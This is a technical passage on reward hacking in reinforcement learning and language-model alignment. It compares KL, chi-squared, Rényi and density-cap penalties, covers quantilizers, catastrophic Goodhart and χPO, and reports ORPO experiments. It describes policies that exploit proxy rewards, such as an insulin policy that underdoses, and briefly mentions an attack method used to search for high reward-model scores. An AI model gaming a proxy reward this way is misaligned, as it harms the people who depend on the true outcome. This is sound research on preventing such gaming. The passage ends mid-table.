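Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the problem with their insulin simulator, in which the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. The trained policy and the reference policy typically give similar doses, though the trained policy is somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. But the patient's glucose levels differ enormously, and under the trained policy they typically lie far outside the healthy range.

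For example, suppose that at every step food raises a simplified patient's glucose level by 10 points, each unit of insulin lowers it by 1 point, and nothing else affects it. The reference policy gives 10 units on average, and its doses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The trained policy gives 9.5 units on average with the same variation. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the square of the distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations. For a single dose this is (0.5 / 2)² / 2 ≈ 0.031, so an observer could hardly tell from one dose which policy had given it.

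After 100 doses, the average glucose level under the trained policy is 50 points higher. The random variation in the doses partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the level is only 2 × √100 = 20 points. The means of the two glucose distributions are therefore 2.5 standard deviations apart, and fewer than one in 150 patients on the reference policy would have a level as high as the average patient on the trained policy. The KL divergence between the distributions is about 3.1, a hundred times the average action divergence per step, which is still 0.031. Real patients' bodies correct some of the drift, so the numbers are only illustrative, but persistent underdosing pushes glucose in the same direction at every step.

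A penalty on occupancy measures depends directly on glucose levels, because those levels are part of the state. In the full simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found no action-penalty coefficient that raised the median true reward above the reference policy's.

### Penalties for harmless differences

Action penalties also make the opposite error of heavily penalizing changes that have no consequences. In states 1 and 2 of the four-state environment, for example, both actions lead back to the same state. Suppose we change the example slightly, so that in these two states the reference policy picks the first action 90% of the time and a trained policy picks the second action 90% of the time. If the policies are otherwise identical, they spend the same share of time in every state and get the same return under both the proxy and true rewards.

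The action KL divergence in each of the two states is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76. The agent spends three quarters of its time in these two states, so the average per step is about 1.32. The average for the trained policy that did real damage in state 3 was 0.00033, so the action penalty is about 4,000 times larger for the harmless policy than for the harmful one. With the coefficient of 254 that just offset the hack, the penalty for the harmless change would be 335, while no policy in this environment can gain more than 0.25 in proxy reward. Summing the divergence over a run instead of averaging it does not help, since that multiplies both figures by 100.

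Comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities removes this error only if the measures leave out the actions. For the harmless policy, the chi-squared divergence between the shares of time spent in each state-action pair is about 5.3, so this comparison also penalizes the policy. The divergence between the shares of time spent in each state is zero, and a designer can use this comparison here because neither reward depends on the action. If a reward depends on the action, two actions that lead to the same state may differ in value, so the designer has to include the actions.

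## Which assumption about the proxy supports which penalty

The action penalties in the previous section failed because small changes added up over many steps. That cannot happen in a single decision, such as one response to one prompt, where the action probabilities are the occupancy measure. A penalty can still fail in this setting if it uses the wrong divergence, and the right divergence depends on what the designer can assume about the proxy's error.

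Let the error of an outcome be its proxy reward minus its true reward, with both on the same scale. For any policy,

true gain = proxy gain − (average error under the trained policy − average error under the reference policy)

The designer can measure the proxy gain, so the task is to limit how much the average error can grow. The table lists four assumptions that make this possible. D is again the root divergence. The hidden cost of an outcome is the amount by which the proxy overstates the outcome's true reward, or zero if the proxy doesn't overstate it.

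| Assumption about the error | What the designer limits | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Its size is at most c for every outcome | Nothing | True gain ≥ proxy gain − 2c |
| Under the reference policy, its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation s | KL divergence | True gain ≥ proxy gain − s × √(2 × KL) |
| Under the reference policy, its standard deviation is at most v | Chi-squared divergence | True gain ≥ proxy gain − v × D |
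| Under the reference policy, the hidden cost averages at most k | Density ratio, to at most 1/q | Hidden cost averages at most k/q |

Each assumption about the proxy is weaker than the one above it and requires a stricter limit on the policy. Capping the density ratio at 1/q keeps the chi-squared divergence at or below 1/q − 1, which keeps the KL divergence at or below ln(1/q).

### One outcome in a million

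Suppose a single decision has three possible outcomes, with both rewards measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Reference probability | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | About 1/2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Poor | About 1/2 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Exploit | 0.000001 | 500 | −500 |

The good and poor outcomes contribute 0.75 to the average product of the two rewards, and the exploit contributes 0.000001 × 500 × (−500) = −0.25, so the correlation r is 0.5. A designer who draws 10,000 outcomes from the reference policy will probably see no exploit and measure a correlation of 1.

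Now training raises the exploit's probability to 0.001 and scales the other two down in proportion. The proxy return rises by about 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 and the true return falls by 0.5. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(1,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A KL penalty makes this change unprofitable only if its coefficient is above about 85. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.001² / 0.000001 = 1, which is 170 times larger.

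The error is zero for the good and poor outcomes and 1,000 for the exploit, so its standard deviation is √(0.000001 × 1,000²) = 1. The chi-squared row of the table then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 − 1 × 1 = −0.5, which is the actual gain. Liu and colleagues' sharper bound is also −0.5. A designer who wrongly assumed bell-curve tails with s = 1 would use the KL row and calculate a true gain of at least 0.5 − √(2 × 0.0059) ≈ 0.39, even though the policy does harm.

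A density cap of 10 holds the exploit's probability to 0.00001, so the exploit can cost at most 0.005.

### An error with a known bound

The first row, proved in an earlier section, needs no reference policy to limit the error. Its assumption can be weakened because only overstatement is dangerous. Suppose the proxy never overstates the true reward by more than c, and understates it by at most d on average under the reference policy. Then a policy that maximizes the proxy falls short of the reference policy's true return by at most c + d.

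A designer can try to make c small by building a pessimistic proxy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model for this purpose. Adding a KL penalty during training greatly improved results with the ordinary reward model but worsened them with the pessimistic one.

### Quantilizers and the density cap

The last row has the weakest assumption. The trained policy's average hidden cost equals the average, over the reference policy's outcomes, of the density ratio times the hidden cost. If no ratio exceeds 1/q, that average is at most k/q. A looser limit on the ratio would not guarantee this bound, because all of the hidden cost might lie on an outcome with a ratio above 1/q, and its average would then grow by more than a factor of 1/q.

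Under this cap, the policy with the highest proxy return gives the best-scoring outcomes as much probability as it can, multiplying the probability of the top fraction q by 1/q and giving all other outcomes zero probability. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this policy a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her result that a 0.1-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 10% of the reference distribution, has at most 10 times the expected cost of that distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

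A smaller q raises the average proxy reward but also allows a higher hidden cost. Suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and its average hidden cost is at most 0.01. A q-quantilizer then has an average proxy reward of 1 − q/2, so its true return is at least 1 − q/2 − 0.01/q. The guaranteed return is 0.49 at q = 1 (copying the reference policy), 0.86 at q = 0.14, and −0.005 at q = 0.01.

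A simple way to stay under a cap is to draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The resulting policy can only give a response that was among the n draws, so no density ratio exceeds n. With n = 10 in the three-outcome example, it nearly always gives the good outcome, gives the exploit with probability 0.00001, and has a true gain of about 0.86. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that this best-of-n policy has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n and a chi-squared divergence of at most (n − 1)² / (2n − 1), which are 1.40 and 4.26 for n = 10.

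MIRI lists two situations in which ordinary quantilizers do badly. The first is repeated decisions. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of actions at each of 20 steps is capped at doubling an action's probability at each step, but it can make a whole run 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. A one-in-a-million run can then become nearly certain, so the designer has to apply the cap to whole runs or to occupancy measures. The second is a reference distribution whose ordinary actions often turn out very well or very badly. The average hidden cost k is then large even if the reference policy does well overall, and the bound k/q is too large to be useful.

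### Between the cap and KL

The chi-squared row applies the Cauchy-Schwarz step from the proof of Theorem 5.1 directly to the error. The theorem applies that step to Z̃ − rZ instead, so the two rewards don't have to be on the same scale.

A designer can also choose a limit between the rows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

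Rényi divergence = ln(average of ratioᵅ under the reference policy) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + chi-squared), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy-Schwarz, gives the order of limit that each assumption supports. If the average of the error's size to the power m is finite, then a limit of order m/(m − 1) controls the average error. If only the average size of the error is known (m = 1), infinite order is needed, which is the density cap. If the average square is known (m = 2), order 2 is enough, and if the average fourth power is known (m = 4), order 4/3 is enough.

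KL is at the end of this scale, and it works only under a stronger condition than every power of the error having a finite average. A log-normal error, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, has a finite average for every power, so a penalty of any order above 1 works for it, but KL does not.

### Why KL is enough when tails are light

The KL guarantee comes from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. Take the reference distribution and multiply each outcome's probability by e^(t × error), for some positive t, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The KL divergence of the trained policy from this new distribution cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

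t × (average error under the trained policy) ≤ KL + ln(average of e^(t × error) under the reference policy)

An error is sub-Gaussian with scale s if, for every t, the last term is at most t × (its reference average) + t²s²/2, which is the value for a bell curve with standard deviation s. The average error can then grow by at most KL/t + ts²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 × KL) / s, where it equals s × √(2 × KL), the figure in the table.

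Mroueh proved this inequality for the reward itself, where it limits how much any policy can raise the reward at a given KL divergence. For a bounded reward, the simpler Pinsker inequality gives the same square-root form. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also bounds the improvement in true reward from above by the square root of the KL divergence. Such a bound protects against reward hacking only when the designer applies it to the error, because a bound on the true reward limits how much the policy can improve.

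When the proxy's error is sub-Gaussian, KL is a good choice of penalty. For small departures from the reference policy, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so the two guarantees agree. When the departure is large, KL allows more of it for the same bound on error. A policy that produces only outcomes from a random 1% of the reference distribution has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. If the error is Gaussian, the KL guarantee limits the increase in average error to 3.0 standard deviations, and the chi-squared guarantee limits it to 9.9. A correlated proxy gets the same benefit if Z̃ − rZ is sub-Gaussian with scale s, because the proof of Theorem 5.1 still works with s × √(2 × KL) in place of √(1 − r²) × D.

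KL is also easier to measure. An engineer can average the logarithms of the density ratios over a modest sample, whereas a few very large ratios can dominate an average of the ratios themselves.

The three-outcome example violates the assumption. A bounded variable is always sub-Gaussian, but its scale may be far above its standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is 1, but the exploit's error of 1,000 gives a scale of about 190. With the correct scale, the KL guarantee for the harmful policy is 0.5 − 190 × 0.109 ≈ −20, which is true but too low to be useful.

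### Exponential and linear reweighting

The penalties also produce different policies. Suppose training maximizes the proxy return minus a coefficient times a divergence. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot increase this objective, so the proxy reward minus the marginal penalty must be the same for every outcome that has positive probability under the policy.

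With u for the density ratio, the marginal KL penalty is β(ln u + 1) for a coefficient β. Setting the proxy minus this penalty equal to a constant gives

u = e^(proxy/β) / (a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one)

The marginal chi-squared penalty is 2λ(u − 1) for a coefficient λ, which gives

u = 1 + (proxy − m) / (2λ), or zero where this is negative

Here m is the reference policy's average proxy reward, as long as no ratio reaches zero. Penalizing the square root of the divergence also gives a straight line, but with a different slope.

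With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the two rules nearly agree for small proxy rewards but soon diverge for larger ones. The next table shows this for a proxy whose average is zero, with the KL rule's values given before rescaling.

| Proxy reward | KL ratio | Chi-squared ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 148 | 6 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 500 | 10²¹⁷ | 501 |

The exponential grows without bound as the proxy reward increases, so a high enough proxy reward can make up for an outcome's low probability, even if it is one in a million or one in 10²⁰⁰. The best policies in the three-outcome example are as follows.

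| Limit on the policy | Exploit's probability | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, coefficient 1 | Almost 1 | 500 | −500 |
| KL, coefficient 455 | 0.000003 | 0.0026 | 0.0006 |
| Chi-squared, coefficient 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.00001 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The best coefficient for a KL penalty here is 455, and any coefficient below about 260 lowers the true return. A KL penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit also stops the policy from choosing good outcomes over poor ones. At λ = 1, the chi-squared policy moves 43% of the way from the even split to always avoiding the poor outcome, and at λ = 0.5 it moves 87% of the way. The exploit then lowers its true return by 0.25, and the better ordinary outcomes raise it by 0.75. A chi-squared coefficient below about 0.14 is too small, because the exploit then outweighs everything else.

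The exponential form also gives the exact proxy gain of a KL-penalized policy. The logarithm of the policy's density ratio is proxy/β minus a constant. The average of this logarithm is the KL divergence under the trained policy, and minus the KL divergence in the other direction under the reference policy. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the constant, so the proxy gain is β times the sum of the two divergences. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves this result. In the example without the exploit, with β = 1, the divergences are 0.27 and 0.34, and the proxy gain is 0.61.

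### Heavy-tailed error

The exploit is a single outcome, but the same problem arises whenever extreme errors are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy exceeds any chosen average proxy reward, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy below any chosen positive bound, however small.

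The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because each of those rewards exceeds t. The table sets c = 1 and uses an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. For comparison, its last column applies the same change to a light-tailed error, which exceeds x with probability e^(−x).

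| Threshold t | Probability above t after training | Rise in average error | KL | Chi-squared | KL for the light-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.082 | 100 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 |

With heavy-tailed error, the KL divergence approaches zero while the chi-squared divergence grows without limit. With light-tailed error, the KL divergence stays near 1.

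Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where each new word or word fragment extends the text in a fixed way and the reward depends only on the finished text. They also prove that when the true reward is light-tailed, its average cannot change much at a small KL divergence. A policy can therefore earn an enormous proxy reward while its true return stays about the same. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under Definition 4.2 this need not be reward hacking, because the true return may not fall below the reference policy's. The outcome is worse in the three-outcome example because the true reward there also has an extreme value.

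Training may not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed KL coefficient would more likely drive both the reward and the divergence to infinity. They worry more about the common practice of holding the KL divergence at a target value, because a model can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme and offset the added KL by giving up quality in its ordinary responses.

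Under light tails, they show that the true return of the best KL-penalized policy grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β shrinks. This requires the error to be independent of an unbounded true reward. The best policy weights each outcome by e^((true reward + error)/β), which is a product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error. With independence, the true reward is therefore distributed as if the policy had trained on the true reward alone. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the average true reward rises by 1/β. The printed theorem also allows tails that fall off exponentially, but the result can fail for these. If the error is exponential with average 1 and the true reward is exponential with average 0.5, the average true reward rises only to 1 as β falls to 1, and below that the objective has no maximum. Tails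 lighter than every exponential avoid the problem.

Independence matters as much as the tails do. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the error is zero unless the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the error follows a bell curve with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of true reward and its tails are light. Yet selecting for a very high proxy picks almost only outcomes with a large error, so the average true reward cannot climb past about 1. (The paper prints the limit as 0, but among those outcomes a true reward near 1 needs the least help from the error.)

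The tails also affect quantilizers. Keeping only outcomes whose proxy exceeds a threshold is the same as quantilizing with q equal to the share of outcomes kept. Suppose the true reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error is independent of it and has the 1/x³ tail.

| Proxy threshold | Share of outcomes kept (q) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.29 |
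| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

Stricter selection makes the result worse, because almost everything that passes a high threshold does so because of the error. By contrast, with a bell-curve error of standard deviation 1, a threshold of 3 already gives an average true reward of 0.997. Kwa and colleagues prove the general versions of both results. The density cap still limits the hidden harm, but a strict quantilizer may gain nothing when the error is heavy-tailed.

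Clipping the proxy removes the heavy tail. In the three-outcome example, if the designer clips the proxy at 5 standard deviations, a KL penalty with coefficient 1 gives a true gain of 0.55 instead of −500. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can itself distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profits has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits, even though these are a real part of its returns.

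### The tails of actual reward models

Whether a KL penalty is enough for language models therefore depends partly on how heavy the tails of reward-model error are. Nobody can observe the error directly, so Kwa and colleagues looked at the rewards. They used two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments). They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's text both looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

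Random sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with an attack method built to find inputs that break language models' safeguards. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward, so a KL penalty easily rules it out.

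This evidence favors KL, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove a light-tailed error. Light tails also do not explain why training on small reward models eventually lowers the true reward, as other researchers have found. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the error depends on the true reward, since responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes tend to be bad.

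Zhang and colleagues cite this work as a case of heavy-tailed reward-model scores, though its tests mostly suggested that the scores were not heavy-tailed. They then studied heavy tails that they created by altering the rewards, and attacks that search over token sequences. In both cases, higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme rewards better than KL did, and the proxy agreed better with the reference "gold" reward. This supports stricter penalties where heavy tails exist, but does not show how common such tails are.

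### Scarce data and chi-squared preference optimization

A learned reward can also be wrong because the training data contain too few examples of some responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study this case. People compare pairs of responses from the reference policy, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. Suppose its mean squared error on differences in reward between such pairs is ε². Their Lemma 5.1 shows that when one response in each pair comes from a new policy, the average error is at most a constant times

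√((1 + chi-squared divergence of the new policy) × ε²)

This is the same case as the chi-squared row of the table. It compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward model's arbitrary offsets between prompts don't matter.

An example with four possible responses and 1,000 comparisons illustrates the effect of scarce data. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. The remaining response is worth 0. About one time in seven, neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may guess wrong about which of them is worth 1.

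If it does, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.072 chooses the safe response and the rare, worthless one equally often, for a true return of 0.25. Smaller coefficients do worse, and the best one, about 0.145, gives 0.470. A chi-squared penalty gives 0.499 with a coefficient of 0.125, and 0.474 with a coefficient fifty times smaller. The KL penalty works only in a narrow range of coefficients, and at its best it falls short of the safe response's return by about 30 times as much as the chi-squared penalty does at 0.125.

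Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method called chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. It changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO does this by inverting the exponential rule. If the policy is optimal under a KL penalty, the reward must equal β ln u plus a constant for each prompt, so the comparisons can train the policy directly. χPO replaces ln u with u + ln u, which corresponds to a penalty on chi-squared and KL together. A pure chi-squared penalty can set a ratio to exactly zero, where the inversion fails. The KL part prevents this by keeping every probability above zero.

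Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With n comparisons, the shortfall in true return is at most a constant times √((1 + chi-squared divergence of π*) / n), if the designer tunes the coefficient for π*. The result has several conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response depend exponentially on the difference in reward.
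- The true reward is bounded, and the constant grows exponentially with its range.
- The language model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.
- The rewards that the model's probability ratios imply also stay within a fixed range.

Using π* as the reference policy protects against reward hacking, up to an error that shrinks as the data grow. More comparisons do not help when the proxy is wrong for reasons other than limited data, such as a mistake the raters share.

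In a summarization test, a model with 1 billion parameters was trained with each method, and GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| KL or combined coefficient | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
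| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting of one training pass and a coefficient of 0.05, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. With more training or a weaker penalty, DPO collapses and χPO mostly maintains its performance, as the four-response example would suggest. But the same coefficient is a stronger penalty in χPO, which may explain part of the gap, since χPO's policy also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. The test covers one small model and one task, so it is better evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen coefficient than that its peak performance is higher.

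## Training with an occupancy penalty, and what it achieved

A penalty on occupancy measures requires an estimate of the density ratio, because in a task with many steps an engineer cannot compute the ratio from action probabilities alone. In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2023) introduced Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), an algorithm that penalizes differences between occupancy measures, and tested it on a simple grid world and an autonomous-vehicle task. They later connected it to Theorem 5.1 and tested it in the traffic, pandemic, insulin-dosing and tomato-grid environments. It is unrelated to odds ratio preference optimization, a method for training language models on comparisons that is also called ORPO.

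### Turning the penalty into a reward

ORPO uses the objective that maximizes the bound in Theorem 5.1:

J(π, R̃) − λ × D, with λ = σ̃ × √(1 − r²)

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize the average of a reward, and D is not an average of fixed rewards, because it depends on the whole occupancy measure at once. Calculus gets around this. One plus D² is the sum of μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) over all pairs. A small increase in μ(s, a) therefore raises D² at the rate 2u, where u is the density ratio at that pair, and raises D at the rate u/D. So an agent can train on an adjusted reward:

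R′(s, a) = R̃(s, a) − (λ / D) × (u(s, a) − 1)

An update on R′ changes the policy in the same direction as an update on the full objective. Subtracting 1 from the ratio shifts every reward by the same amount, so it favors no policy. It also makes the current policy's average adjusted reward equal to J(π, R̃) − λD, because the average of u − 1 under that policy is D².

For the invented traffic policy that made clear roads more common and congestion rarer, r is 0.71, σ̃ is 14.1 mph and D is 0.51. So λ is 14.1 × 0.707 = 10, and λ/D is 19.6.

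| Situation | Speed (proxy) | Density ratio | Penalty | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 60 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 44.3 |
| Steady traffic | 40 | 1.0 | 0 | 40 |
| Uneven merging | 40 | 0.8 | −3.9 | 43.9 |
| Congestion | 20 | 0.4 | −11.8 | 31.8 |

The trained policy's adjusted rewards average 41.9, which is its proxy return of 47 minus 10 × 0.51. The reference policy has a divergence of zero, so its objective is 40. Dividing the difference of 1.9 by r × σ̃ = 10 gives 0.19, the improvement that Theorem 5.1 guaranteed for the trained policy.

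The proxy reward is 20 mph higher on a clear road than in steady traffic. The adjustment reduces this difference to 4.3, so the agent still has a reason to seek clear roads, but a weaker one. At the same D, a situation that the agent visited ten times as often as the reference policy would lose 19.6 × 9 ≈ 176, more than any speed could offset.

### The steps of one iteration

The ratios change whenever the policy does, so ORPO recomputes the adjusted rewards throughout training. Each iteration has five steps:

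1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the state-action pairs that each visits.
2. Train a discriminator, a small neural network that gives each pair a number d, to tell the two sets of pairs apart.
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence as the average of eᵈ − 1 over the current policy's pairs.
4. Replace each proxy reward in the current policy's record with the adjusted reward, using eᵈ as the density ratio.
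5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes in a single update.

The discriminator's training loss is the average of ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) over the current policy's pairs plus the average of ln(1 + eᵈ) over the reference policy's pairs. Suppose one pair takes up a share p of the current policy's time and a share q of the reference policy's. It adds p ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + q ln(1 + eᵈ) to the loss, and the derivative of this with respect to d is

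(q eᵈ − p) / (1 + eᵈ)

The derivative is zero when eᵈ = p/q, so the best output is the logarithm of the density ratio. For a clear road in the example, eᵈ is 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8 and d is 0.59. The technique comes from imitation learning, for which Laidlaw and colleagues cite Ho and Ermon (2016).

They checked the discriminator in the insulin simulator, where its output came close to the exact log ratio of the time the two policies spent in each state. The method depends on this accuracy. A discriminator with too little training outputs values near zero everywhere, so every estimated ratio is close to 1. Liu and colleagues later found this problem in the released code.

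For a penalty on the KL divergence, the adjusted reward is simply R̃ − λd, which uses the discriminator's output without exponentiating it.

### Clipping and trimming

Because the chi-squared version exponentiates the discriminator's output, small errors in d can become huge errors in the reward. An output of 20 stands for a ratio of about 485 million, and an output of 89 for a number too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. To guard against this, Laidlaw and colleagues clip the penalty term to between −δ and δ and estimate the divergence with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest 1% of values. When they removed the clipping entirely, the calculations produced invalid numbers and training could not finish.

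Both safeguards make the algorithm depart from the theorem. Clipping caps the penalty at δ, however rarely the reference policy visits a state-action pair. In three environments, the cap is so far above the proxy's standard deviation that it only prevents extreme values. In the pandemic simulator, δ is 0.1 and the proxy's standard deviation is 0.08, so the trained policy would still gain from visiting a pair with a high enough proxy reward, even if the reference policy never visited it.

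Trimming can remove the pairs that contribute most to the divergence. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a state with a density ratio of 10,000, that state adds 100 to the divergence, and the trimmed mean can discard all of it. During training this error is cautious, because D is in the denominator and underestimating it makes the penalty at each pair larger. But a designer who used the trimmed estimate in Theorem 5.1 would get a guarantee that is too high.

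The exact value of δ mattered little. Making it ten times smaller or ten times larger barely changed the median true reward in any of the four environments. In the pandemic simulator, for example, the medians were −10.77 and −10.73, compared with −10.68 at the default. The order of the updates mattered more there. Updating the policy before the discriminator lowered the median to −11.51 and more than doubled the spread across runs.

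### Six penalties in four environments

In the main experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues compared six penalties by applying the chi-squared and KL divergences each to the action probabilities, the share of time in each state, and the share of time at each state-action pair. For chi-squared they tried seven coefficients, from σ̃ down to σ̃/100. For KL, for which the theory gives no coefficient, they tried 13 or 14 over a wider range. They trained every combination with five random seeds, for a total of more than 1,200 runs.

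The table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward over the five seeds, at the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
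| Action chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| State KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
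| True reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

The result is clearest in the insulin simulator. No action penalty improved on the reference policy there, while the state-action chi-squared penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy's score and the score from training on the true reward. The theory predicts that action penalties will fail in this environment, because slightly lower doses add up to very different glucose levels.

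In traffic, the action penalties already prevented the large loss of true reward. The action KL penalty closed 70% of the gap to training on the true reward, and the state-action chi-squared penalty closed 84%. The difference of 0.18 in true reward between them is larger than the spread across seeds but tiny next to the loss of 56 that either one prevents.

Penalizing only the time spent in each state worked worse in traffic. Theorem 5.1 covers this penalty only if neither reward depends on the action, but in traffic the actions are accelerations and both rewards include an acceleration term. The state KL penalty had a good median score, −1.34, but a standard deviation of 22.6. Four scores near −1.34 and one near −58 would produce that spread, so one run in five apparently hacked as badly as runs trained with no penalty.

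Support for chi-squared is weakest in the pandemic simulator. State KL was the best penalty there, though its lead over state chi-squared is smaller than its spread across seeds. Both state penalties did better than both state-action penalties, perhaps because they leave the agent free to change lockdown decisions that lead to the same states. The best result closed only 21% of the gap to training on the true reward, and the action penalties performed at the reference policy's level.

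In the tomato grid, both chi-squared occupancy penalties beat training on the true reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues had included as an upper limit. Training on the true reward must therefore have stopped short of the best policy. The reference policy here is mostly a true-reward policy, so penalizing departures from it steers the agent toward good behavior. The difference between the divergences is also largest here. The table slightly understates the results for the KL penalties, since the full results list 7.62 for state KL and 7.32 for state-action KL at another coefficient, but both are well below 9.

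Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that occupancy penalties consistently outperform action penalties. State-action occupancy penalties did so in all four environments, but state occupancy penalties did not in traffic. Chi-squared penalties beat KL penalties clearly in the tomato grid but only narrowly in insulin dosing, where the state-action scores were −47.6 for chi-squared and −48.9 for KL.

### Choosing the coefficient

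Each score in the table comes from the coefficient with the best median true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a real designer cannot choose this way, because the true reward is not visible to them. The full results for the state-action chi-squared penalty show how much the choice matters. Their second column lists the correlation r at which the formula λ = σ̃ × √(1 − r²) gives each coefficient.

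| Coefficient | Prescribed for r of | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ̃ | 0.99995 | −59.1 | −27.16 | −164 | 0.53 |
| 0.02σ̃ | 0.9998 | −58.2 | −11.17 | −127 | 0.60 |
| 0.05σ̃ | 0.999 | −54.4 | −11.65 | −93 | 9.04 |
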